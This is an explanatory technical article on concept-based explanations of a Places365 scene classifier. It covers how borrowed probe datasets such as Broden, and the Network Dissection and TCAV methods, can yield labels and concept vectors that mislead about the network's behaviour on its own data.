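# Explaining a neural network with concepts labelled in a different dataset

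## Why the concepts come from another dataset

A concept-based explanation uses concepts that people can name, such as "bed", "grass" or "striped", to describe what a trained neural network has learned or why it makes a certain prediction. Most research on these explanations concerns image classifiers. To connect "bed" with what happens inside such a network, researchers need images in which someone has labelled the beds. The network's own training images seldom have these labels, so researchers usually take labelled images from another dataset. If the two datasets differ, the explanation can be correct for the labelled images but misleading about the images that the network normally classifies.

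### A scene classifier and its explanation

A common test case is a ResNet18, a convolutional neural network with 18 layers, trained on Places365. This dataset contains 1,803,460 training photographs from 365 scene classes, such as bedroom or corn field, with 3,068 to 5,000 in each class (Zhou, Khosla et al., *Places*, 2016).

Given a photograph, the network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. It computes the scores in a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into new numbers. A unit is one neuron or convolutional channel in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for an image. A convolutional channel produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, in which each position corresponds to a region of the image. The final layer multiplies the activations of the 512 units before it by learned weights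 and adds them up to get each of the 365 class scores.

Training sets a network's weights but doesn't name its units. Researchers add concepts afterwards, and may attach them to single units, to directions in a layer's activation space, or to terms in a formula that approximates the network's predictions. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula of 37 concepts for the prediction "bedroom", in which "bed" has a weight of +4.2, "coffee table" has −1.5 and "flower" has −0.1. As an explanation, this formula implies that the network tends to predict "bedroom" when there is a bed in the picture and tends not to when there is a coffee table. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) calls explanations of such general trends "global" and explanations of the prediction for one image "local".

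*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe, and focuses on those that a person can attach as a label to an image or a patch of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) also requires a concept to be directly relevant to the prediction. When the concepts come from another dataset, nobody knows beforehand which of them are relevant to the network, so only the wider definition is workable. Under that definition, a concept is a property people can name, such as an object, part, texture or colour, that may be present in an input.

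### Training data, probe dataset and vocabulary

The training data are the images from which the network learned its weights, in this case Places365. The target data are the training images plus others from the same distribution, such as the Places365 test photographs. People usually want to understand the network's predictions on the target data. The probe dataset is the set of images on which researchers run the trained network to produce the explanation. The concept vocabulary is the list of concepts that can appear in the explanation.

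Supervised methods start from labelled examples of each concept, so their explanations can only use concepts labelled in the probe dataset. Unsupervised methods look for recurring patterns among the activations and need no labels, but people may be unable to interpret those patterns.

One dataset could serve as training data, probe dataset and source of the vocabulary only if its images were labelled with the concepts. Places365 gives each photograph a single label, for its scene. Crowd workers checked one category at a time, such as "cliff", and answered yes or no for each photograph. The label "bedroom" therefore doesn't record whether the photograph shows a bed, a lamp or a window.

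Marking objects takes far longer. *What's the Point* (2015), a paper on faster forms of labelling, reports that recording which of 20 object classes occur in a photograph from PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark, takes 20 seconds. Outlining the objects as well brings the time to 239.7 seconds, because an average image contains 2.8 of them and each outline takes 79 seconds. At that rate, labelling the Places365 training photographs would take about 120,000 hours and cover only 20 object classes.

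A longer vocabulary also makes consistent labelling harder. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of about 25,000 images. A single expert outlined an average of 29 segments per image and invented new class names as new things appeared. When the expert relabelled 61 of the images six months later, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label as before. Two outside annotators labelled 20 of the images and disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. The annotator who disagreed less did so mainly because they had left out objects.

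For these reasons, few datasets have detailed concept labels, and Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by whether labels are available. The most common choice is Broden, which *CE-FAM* (2025) still describes as widely used. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not regard labelling the training images as the only remedy, and they warn that it may lead to overfitting, where an explanation fits the training images but fails on new ones.

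### What Broden contains

For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden, to name a network's units by comparing their activation maps with outlined concepts. They merged five existing collections: ADE (the ADE20K images), Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. They also used a program to label every pixel with one of eleven common colour names. Schwalbe counts 63,305 images in Broden.

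| Category | Classes | Source | Average images per class | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | outlined region |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | outlined region |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | generated automatically | 59,250 | individual pixels |

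The class counts in the table add up to 1,376, but Bau and colleagues use 1,197 concepts, a figure that later papers repeat.

To merge the collections, Bau and colleagues matched every class to an English word, joined labels that shared a synonym, and ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They excluded 29 synonyms as too general, for instance "machine" for "car". One pixel can have several labels. A black pixel that Pascal-Part lists under "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden includes only labels with at least 10 images.

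Ten images is a low threshold, and Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* that the classes were too unbalanced for training a segmentation network. Their reworked version, Broden+, keeps only objects that appear in at least 50 images and cover at least 50,000 pixels, and it merges similar labels. It has 335 object classes, compared with 584 in the original.

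The images also differ in what kinds of labels they have, because each source collection was made for a different purpose. An OpenSurfaces photograph of a kitchen may have a label for the wood of the cabinets but none for the stove. In Broden+, OpenSurfaces and the texture collection together supply 24,782 of the 57,095 images (43%), and neither provides object labels. The lack of a "stove" label is therefore evidence that an image contains no stove only if the image comes from a collection that labelled objects.

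### Four kinds of mismatch

A distribution shift is a difference between two datasets in what they contain, how often it appears, or how it looks. A shift between a probe dataset and the target data can take four forms.

The vocabulary may include concepts that do not occur in the target inputs. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) examined a network that adds colour to grey photographs. Broden's vocabulary includes "red", but the network's inputs contain no red, and Zhou and colleagues found almost no units that detect colours. Other concepts occur in the inputs but are not labelled there, such as beds, which are common in Places365. It is hard to tell whether a rarer object in Broden's vocabulary is absent or only unlabelled, because somebody would have to search 1.8 million photographs for it.

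Conversely, the target data may contain a concept that the vocabulary lacks. Schwalbe mentions a network that predicts diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Researchers analysed it with diagnostic concepts such as microaneurysms. Broden covers everyday scenes and surfaces and has no label for microaneurysms. A unit that responded to them would either score badly against every Broden concept or be given the name of one that happened to resemble them. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which means that a low score doesn't prove that a unit is meaningless to people.

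The share of images that contain a concept, called its base rate, may differ between the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared two subsets of Broden and found dogs in 12.0% of the 10,103 Pascal images but in only 0.5% of the 19,733 ADE20K images. A method that learns about dogs therefore has roughly 1,200 examples in Pascal and 100 in ADE20K. The rates for chairs are much closer, 13.5% in Pascal and 16.7% in ADE20K. Nobody has measured the base rate of dogs in Places365, but it cannot be close to both 12.0% and 0.5%.

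Finally, the same concept may differ in appearance or context between datasets. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room around them, while ADE20K's show the whole room. ADE20K resembles Places365 in this respect, since its makers took some of their images from Places and chose images to cover the scene categories of SUN, an older collection from which Places also took its list of categories.

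Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried to measure the total mismatch. They replaced the final layer of the Places365 network with a new one, trained only on probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer agreed with the original in 63.7% of cases with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20K. In a comparable test on a bird classifier, with probe images from the same collection as its training images, agreement reached 89.3%. They treat these figures as upper bounds on how much of the network a concept-based explanation can capture with a given probe dataset. That reading seems too strict, because the original final layer would score 100% on the same test. The shortfall reflects what the new layer could learn from the probe images. Pascal has only about half as many images as ADE20K, so some of the gap between the two may come from the number of images and not their content.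 The ranking is still plausible, given where the ADE20K images come from.

### Two claims that an explanation may make

People can read an explanation as a claim about how the network responds to any input. For example, if a picture from any source contains a dog, a certain unit becomes active or a class score changes. They can also read it as a claim about the network's predictions on the target data, for example that the presence of dogs in Places365 photographs helps determine what the network predicts.

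The claim about the response can be true even when the claim about target predictions is false. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used Pascal as the probe dataset, their formula for "corn field" had "dog" among its top concepts. Suppose a dog in the picture does change the corn-field score. If hardly any of the Places365 photographs that the network classifies as corn fields contain a dog, dogs account for hardly any of those predictions. Someone auditing the classifier with this formula would spend effort on dogs and could miss the features the predictions depend on.

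Conversely, the presence of a sconce may predict the network's output well on the target data even though no unit responds to sconces. This can happen if sconces usually hang in hotel lobbies and the network responds to the rest of the lobby.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To support a claim about the response, researchers have to change the concept while keeping the rest of the input fixed, and see whether the activation or score changes. A correlation on probe images is not enough, because dogs appear together with grass, people and sofas. To support a claim about target predictions, researchers need images from the target distribution, or at least a good estimate of how often the concept occurs there and in what surroundings. Faithfulness is the usual term for how closely an explanation matches what the network computes on the inputs in question. Because faithfulness depends on the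 inputs, the same explanation can be faithful on Pascal and unfaithful on Places365.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that people can use these explanations only for images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. This rule is sensible for weights that come from correlations on the probe images, but stricter than necessary for a response that researchers have confirmed by intervention. Such a response may well extend to other images, although researchers would have to test how far.

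## Labelling single units by overlap with segmented images

The simplest concept-based explanation names a single unit. Researchers may call a unit in the Places365 network a "bed" detector, for example, because its strongest activations tend to fall on beds. Bau and colleagues automated this naming with Network Dissection, which picks the concept whose outlined regions best overlap the positions where the unit is most active. The method works on any convolutional network and requires no further training.

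### How a unit gets its label

For a unit $k$ and a concept $c$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on every image $x$ in the probe dataset and store the unit's activation map, $A_k(x)$.
2. Collect the activations $a_k$ from all positions in all of these maps and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which estimates the values between neighbouring positions. The enlarged map is $S_k(x)$.
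4. Turn the enlarged map into a binary mask, $M_k(x)$, which marks every pixel where $S_k(x) \geq T_k$.
5. Compare this mask with $L_c(x)$, the mask of the pixels that carry the label $c$, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) for the whole dataset.
6. Repeat step 5 for every concept and keep the one with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The formula for step 5 is

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

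where the vertical bars stand for the number of pixels. The numerator is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present. The denominator is the area where at least one of the two is the case. An IoU of 1 means that the two masks coincide in every image, and 0 means that they never touch.

The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same category as $c$. When Bau and colleagues score a unit for "stove", they therefore exclude OpenSurfaces photographs, which lack object labels. Otherwise, correctly responding to an unlabelled stove would lower the unit's score.

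When a unit's overlap exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, Bau and colleagues label it with only the top one. To compare whole layers, they count the different concepts among each layer's labels and call this the number of unique detectors.

IoU has an advantage over simpler measures because it penalises concepts that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a unit that is active only on dogs and cats. Recall, which here means the share of the active inputs that belong to the concept, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", while IoU is perfect only for "pet". IoU can identify "pet" only if the vocabulary includes it. If the vocabulary had only "dog" and "cat", and two of the three active inputs were dogs, "dog" would score highest, with an IoU of 0.67.

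### What comes from the probe dataset

Everything in this calculation except the network comes from the probe dataset, including the images, masks, names and threshold. A different probe dataset can therefore give the same unit a different label.

The threshold is relative, which makes this more likely. A unit counts as active at its strongest 0.5% of activations, however weak they are. Suppose a unit responds to ice rinks and reaches activations of 20 on Places365, but the probe dataset contains no ice rinks and its images never push the unit above 3. The threshold might then be 2, and the unit would still be active on 0.5% of positions, wherever something looks slightly like an ice rink. If enough of those positions were on swimming pools, the unit would be labelled a "swimming pool" detector. Researchers could notice such a case by comparing the threshold with the unit's activations on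 the target data, which requires no concept labels, but this check isn't part of Network Dissection.

Even when the images suit the unit, the label is only the closest one available. In a version of AlexNet (an early convolutional network) trained on Places, people described one unit in the fourth layer as a detector of windows, but its top Broden label was "chequered". They described another as a detector of horizontal lines, but its top label was "crosswalk". Bau and colleagues also show two units in GoogLeNet that no single object name describes. One responds to both horses and dogs, and the other to both white ellipsoids and jets.

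Bau and colleagues have evidence that the procedure would not find a label for just anything. They took the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted sum of the original ones but preserves the layer's information. Each new unit is still active on 0.5% of positions and still gets the label with the best of about 1,200 scores. Yet the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, so most of the labels depend on something particular to the original units. The remaining 20% is a rough estimate of how many concepts the procedure would find in arbitrary directions, although some of those directions may really encode the concepts they are labelled with.

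### Concepts that cover too much or too little

How much of the probe dataset a concept covers limits the IoU that any unit can reach. Suppose for simplicity that all images count. Let $a$ be the share of the area where the unit is active, which is 0.005, and let $p$ be the share that the concept covers. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. The highest possible IoU is therefore

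$$IoU_{max} = \frac{\min(a, p)}{\max(a, p)}$$

For a concept that covers a fraction $p$ of the image area, the highest possible intersection over union is $0.005/p$ if the concept covers more area than the unit's activity. This falls below 0.04 when $p$ exceeds 12.5%. For a smaller concept, the maximum is $p/0.005$, which falls below 0.04 when $p$ is less than 0.02%. No unit can count as a detector of a concept outside these limits, even if all the unit's activity lies on the concept or covers every instance of it.

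The same quantities determine how much of a unit's activity lies on the concept at a given IoU. If this share is $f$, the overlap is $fa$ and the union is $a + p - fa$, which gives

$$f = \frac{IoU}{1 + IoU} \cdot \frac{a + p}{a}$$

| Area covered by the concept | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's activity on the concept at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | cannot reach 0.04 |
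| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | cannot reach 0.04 |

In practice the limits are less exact, because only images with labels of the right category count, and a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the area in those images. Enlarging the activation maps also changes the active area slightly.

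For colours the limits apply almost in full, because every pixel in Broden has a colour label. The eleven colours together cover the whole area, so the average colour covers 9.1% of it. A unit active only on a colour of that size would have an IoU of 0.055, barely enough for a label. No unit can be labelled with a colour that covers more than an eighth of the area.

Large objects may have the same problem. In their appendix, Ramaswamy and colleagues list the labels of 123 units in the Places365 network, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal as the probe dataset. None of the 246 labels is "wall", "sky", "floor" or "tree". Perhaps no unit specialises in these, but the ceiling on their scores would produce the same result.

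Two probe datasets can also have different ceilings for the same concept. The base rate of dogs, for example, is 24 times as high in Pascal as in ADE20K. If a dog fills a tenth of the picture on average, dogs cover 1.2% of the area in Pascal and 0.05% in ADE20K, and the highest possible IoU for "dog" is 0.42 in Pascal and 0.10 in ADE20K. With ADE20K, a unit that detects dogs could therefore be labelled with another concept that has a far higher ceiling.

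Variants of the method change these limits. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies Network Dissection to chest X-rays, with eight diseases as the concepts, and sums only over the images that contain the concept. The limits then depend on how large a disease appears in those images, not on how rare it is. The drawback is that a unit's score doesn't fall if the unit is just as active in X-rays of patients without the disease. *dissect_all.sh*, a script with settings for a later version of the method, runs a segmentation network on Places images instead of using hand-drawn masks, and counts the top 1% of activations. With the same minimum IoU of 0.04, the limits become 0.04% and 25% of the area.

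The activation threshold can thus affect which kinds of concepts appear as labels. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) confirms this for 100 randomly chosen units, which it labels with logical combinations of concepts. As the threshold falls, some categories of label become more common and others less common. According to the paper, the larger active area at lower thresholds is probably not a sufficient explanation, because it also increases the overlap with small concepts. But a larger active area also increases the union, and once it exceeds the size of a concept, that concept's highest possible IoU starts to fall. This limit alone would therefore favour larger concepts.

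### Reading the score

Suppose a probe dataset has 10 million positions and a unit is active on 50,000 of them. "Pool table" covers 100,000 positions, and the unit is active on 10,000 of those. The union is 50,000 + 100,000 − 10,000 = 140,000, so the IoU is 10,000/140,000 = 0.071. In a second probe dataset of the same size, the unit is also active on 50,000 positions. "Horse" covers 150,000 positions, and the unit is active on 30,000 of those, so the union is 170,000 and the IoU is 0.176.

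Both scores are well above 0.04, so the unit is labelled a "pool table" detector with one dataset and a "horse" detector with the other. But only 20% of its activity in the first dataset lies on pool tables, and 60% in the second lies on horses. Someone who reads only the label "pool table" would not know that the unit is usually active on something else.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues don't justify it. He adds that even the best examples they show have an IoU of only about 0.3, and that as many as 37 units in one ResNet are labelled "airplane". He considers this weak evidence that single units represent human concepts.

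Part of this criticism depends on misreading IoU as a percentage of agreement. If a concept covers 1.7% of the area, the maximum IoU is 0.3, which a unit reaches only when all its activity lies on the concept. If a unit were active at random positions, the share of its activity on any concept would equal $p$, and its IoU would always be less than 0.005, well below a score of 0.04. But real activations are clustered, and the label is the concept with the highest of many scores, so chance can produce an IoU higher than 0.005.

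Freiesleben's objection is stronger for small concepts. As the table shows, a unit can count as a detector of a concept that covers 0.5% of the area even when less than 8% of the unit's activity falls on that concept. *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It took units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors, and tested how well their activations could distinguish images with the object from images without it. The units missed many of the objects and often responded when the object was absent.

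Bau and colleagues reported that changing the IoU threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves their ranking stable. This supports their main use of the method, which was to compare networks. The stable ranking doesn't help someone who wants to know what one unit detects, because a ranking can be stable even if many individual labels are wrong.

A low score can also be misleading. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit in the third layer of a Places365 ResNet18 whose IoU for "ocean" was 0, although ocean images were among those with the highest average activation. The unit may respond moderately across the whole picture, which would raise its average but leave few or no positions in its top 0.5%. The paper instead scores concepts by AUC, the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image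 without it. The two measures usually agree. For another unit in the same network, concepts with a high IoU also had a high AUC.

### What people thought of the labels

Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the labels for AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier version of Places365. For comparison, they used descriptions from an older study, in which three people wrote a short phrase about the image patches that activated a unit most. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters agreed with its description.

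For each interpretable unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. Zhou and colleagues add that the human phrases and the Network Dissection labels appeared in random order, and raters didn't know which was which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human description accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
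| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Network Dissection did worst in the first layer, where units respond to colours, edges and simple patterns. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures suit only a minority of these units. In the last layer, raters accepted 75% of Network Dissection's labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human descriptions of the same texture units. For the 21 scene units, they accepted 86% of Network Dissection's labels and 81% of the human descriptions.

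These percentages probably overstate how often the labels are right, because they leave out the units that people couldn't describe. The last layer has 62 such units out of 256, and some of them may still have had a Broden label. The raters also saw only the regions with the strongest activations, so their answers don't show what a unit responds to more weakly.

Bau and colleagues expect low scores when Broden lacks the relevant concept, which would at least be a warning to the user. The ratings show that a unit may instead get a label that raters reject, as happened in most cases in the first layer.

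### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the labels change with the probe dataset, which the raters' comparison of labels with human descriptions didn't test. They ran Network Dissection on the second-to-last layer of the Places365 ResNet18, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal. They used CSAILVision's *NetDissect-Lite*, a simpler implementation whose faster upsampling makes its results differ slightly from the original's.

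Of the 512 units, 123 had a label above 0.04 with both datasets, and they compared the two labels for each of these. According to the main text, 60 of the 123 units (49%) had very different labels. The appendix, which lists every unit, gives 69 (56%), and there is no explanation for the discrepancy in either place. Classifying the labels also involves some judgement. In the appendix, "runway" and "airplane" count as similar, while "car" and "bus" count as very different.

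The following units are among the 69. For each label, the table gives the unit's IoU on both datasets.

| Unit | ADE20K label | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal | Pascal label | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 | horse | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | 0.000 | bicycle | 0.018 | 0.201 |
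| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | tvmonitor | 0.000 | 0.086 |
| 383 | bed | 0.069 | 0.010 | curtain | 0.064 | 0.079 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are not the reason for the disagreement. To test whether each dataset was bringing out a different concept in the same unit, they checked whether the units also scored above 0.04 for their second label. Only seven of the 69 did, five on Pascal and two on ADE20K, and none on both.

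The two datasets might also merely use different words. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms when they built Broden, but missed some. ADE20K images have the labels "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal images have "bus", "airplane" and "train". Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for this when they compared the labels. In their list, 24 of the 123 units have the same word from both datasets, 16 have two names for more or less the same thing, such as "plant" and "pottedplant", and 14 have related words, such as "sea" and "water". These 54 units are not among the 69.

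Their check for polysemantic units doesn't allow for synonyms. In 25 of the 69 cases, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane", "train" or "tvmonitor", and its score on ADE20K is exactly zero. ADE20K has other names for these objects (for "tvmonitor" the nearest is "computer"), so the score would be zero even if the unit responded to every bus in the dataset. The check therefore can't rule out that these 25 units respond to both concepts.

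Synonyms still don't explain why the label changed. Unit 257 was labelled "tent" on ADE20K with a score of only 0.042, even though "autobus" was also available. Its score for "autobus" must therefore have been 0.042 or less, compared with 0.279 for "bus" on Pascal.

In at least 28 of the 69 cases, both datasets have a name for both objects. For 13 units, each label scores above zero on the other dataset, which is possible only if somebody labelled the object there. For another 14, the Pascal label is one of the four renamed objects and the ADE20K label scores above zero on Pascal. The remaining case is unit 239, which scores 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20K. It scores zero for "pool table" on Pascal, but a few other units have small positive scores for that label, so Pascal does include it.

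In some of the other cases, a word may really be missing. Four units have the ADE20K label "cradle", and all four score zero for it on Pascal, where their labels are "bus", "cat", "chair" and "train". If these units do detect cradles, Pascal had no word for them and the procedure substituted another. The substitution would not be apparent from the scores, since the units labelled "bus" and "train" have higher IoUs for those labels on Pascal (0.112 and 0.132) than for "cradle" on ADE20K (0.081 and 0.061).

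Where both words exist in both datasets, a unit's labels may plausibly differ because the objects cover different amounts of area in each dataset. Eleven units received the bus, aeroplane, train or computer label from both datasets. All 11 scored higher on Pascal, nine of them more than twice as high. This would happen if these objects covered less of the area in ADE20K, which would also make other concepts more likely to become a unit's label there.

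The score fell by a factor of more than six for unit 257, compared with about three for the two units that are bus detectors on both datasets. Tents or other things in ADE20K may activate unit 257 more strongly than buses do. This would raise the unit's threshold, so buses that count as active in Pascal would not count as active in ADE20K. Testing this would require scoring the unit on both datasets with the same threshold, which Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report doing. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, especially for concepts with few images.

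The labels also suggest that some words serve as a catch-all. Seven of the 69 units get the label "pool table" with ADE20K, but with Pascal they get the labels airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and television monitor.

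## Concept directions learned from borrowed examples

A network may need many units to represent one concept, and each of those units may help to represent others. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) therefore represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space, called a concept activation vector, rather than as a single unit. Its method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), estimates whether a small step in that direction would raise a class score.

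TCAV needs example images of a concept but no outlines, and the images can come from any source. Kim and colleagues consider this the main benefit, because explanations are not limited to the network's own labels and training data. To explain the class "dumbbell", for instance, they used a search engine to collect 30 pictures of each concept, and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried.

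### From example images to a TCAV score

The procedure for a concept $C$ and a class $k$ is as follows:

1. Collect positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which are usually random images.
2. Run the network on these images and store the activations of one layer as a vector $a(x)$ for each image $x$.
3. Train a linear classifier to distinguish the positive examples from the negative ones by their activations.
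4. Take the classifier's weights and scale them to length 1. The result, $v_C$, is the concept activation vector. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the positive examples.
5. For each target image of class $k$, compute how fast the class score changes as the activations move in the direction of $v_C$. This rate is the directional derivative, $S_{C,k}(x)$.
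6. Compute the share of these images for which the derivative is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

If $h_k$ is the function that computes the class score from the layer's activations, the formulas for steps 5 and 6 are

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

$$TCAV_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

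where $X_k$ is the set of target images of class $k$. If the derivative for "dog" is positive for 150 out of 200 photographs of corn fields, the TCAV score is 0.75. The size of the derivative makes no difference, so 150 tiny increases outweigh 50 large decreases. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use a measure that takes the size into account.

The first four steps use the probe dataset. The last two use target images, but no concept labels for them. Researchers can therefore compute the derivative for "dog" on a photograph without a dog, and the TCAV score can be 1 even if the target data contains no dogs. A high score describes how the network responds to the concept direction, not what it predicts on the target data.

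The target images may even have no influence on the TCAV score. In the Places365 ResNet18, the final layer computes each class score as $h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where $a$ contains the 512 activations before it. The gradient is $w_k$ for every image, so the derivative along $v_C$ is always $w_k \cdot v_C$. The TCAV score at this layer is therefore 1 if this product is positive and 0 if it is negative, whichever photographs the researchers use. In earlier layers the gradient usually varies between images, so the score can fall between 0 and 1.

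A high score for a concept that is uncommon in a class can still be useful. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that is more common in grade 2. This fits the network's errors, since it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. In this case, the concept did occur in the kind of images the network classifies.

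### What the significance test rules out

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. To detect meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random negative examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra", but the result failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always had the highest score for zebras.

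The test protects against scores that depend on one particular draw of negative examples, but not against anything the positive examples have in common, because they stay the same in every run. If most of the dog pictures also show grass, and few of the random pictures do, all 500 vectors will point partly towards grass. A significant score then shows that the direction consistently affects the class score, but the effect may be due to the grass.

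Reusing the positive examples also makes the runs less independent than the t-test assumes. Suppose that the "concept" is a random set of 50 images, and each run compares its mean activation with that of 50 other random images. Half of the variance in the resulting vectors comes from the 50 images that all the runs share. The scores may then fall consistently on one side of 0.5, and with 500 runs even a small difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that compares the scores with those of random vectors. This is a better safeguard if the random vectors come from different sets of positive examples, but it still cannot distinguish dogs from grass.

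Kim and colleagues found that the vectors also reflect the context in which a concept appears. They trained a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes, not used in training, by their similarity to it. The top three showed pinstripes, which they relate to the suits and ties that a CEO may wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties with a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women. They suggest using such sorting to find biases in the example images.

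Context can include the general look of a dataset. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, takes 120 images each of striped, zigzagged and dotted textures from Broden, but draws its random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier can partly separate striped images from random ones by recognising close-ups of textures, whatever their pattern, so the "striped" vector may also point towards close-ups. Relative TCAV, a variant from Kim and colleagues, uses other concepts as the negative examples. Comparing "striped" with "dotted" and "zigzagged" should cancel out most of what the texture images share. The score then measures only whether stripes matter more than the other two patterns.

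### The same concept learned from two datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether two probe datasets give the same vector for the same concept. They trained one set of classifiers on ADE20K and another on Pascal, using the 512 activations before the final layer of the Places365 ResNet18 as inputs. Each classifier's positive and negative examples came from the same dataset, so it could not benefit from differences between datasets. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights, and 20% for testing.

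Ramaswamy and colleagues selected 32 concepts with a base rate above 1%. For each concept, they measured the AUC of both classifiers (50% is chance and 100% is perfect) and the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite). The following table shows some of their results.

| Concept | AUC on ADE20K | AUC on Pascal | Cosine similarity |
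|---|---|---|---|
| ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| person | 92.2% | 92.1% | 0.253 |
| car | 96.9% | 90.3% | 0.147 |
| sky | 98.9% | 79.8% | 0.104 |
| chair | 90.5% | 89.6% | 0.034 |
| sofa | 95.9% | 91.2% | −0.009 |
| rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 92.0% | 88.1% | 0.087 |

The classifiers work well on the datasets they come from, but their vectors are almost perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.078 in their text and 0.087 in their table. The 32 individual values have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the figure in the text is probably the median.

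For comparison, the cosine similarity of two random directions in 512 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$. About 2% of random pairs, or fewer than one in 32, would have a similarity above 0.088. Of the 32 concepts, 14 have a similarity above 0.088, and 29 have a positive similarity. The two datasets therefore agree slightly. This comparison is approximate, because the activations are correlated and the classifiers' weights are unlikely to be spread evenly over all directions. A better baseline would be the similarity between vectors for different concepts, such as "sofa" from ADE20K and "rock" from Pascal.

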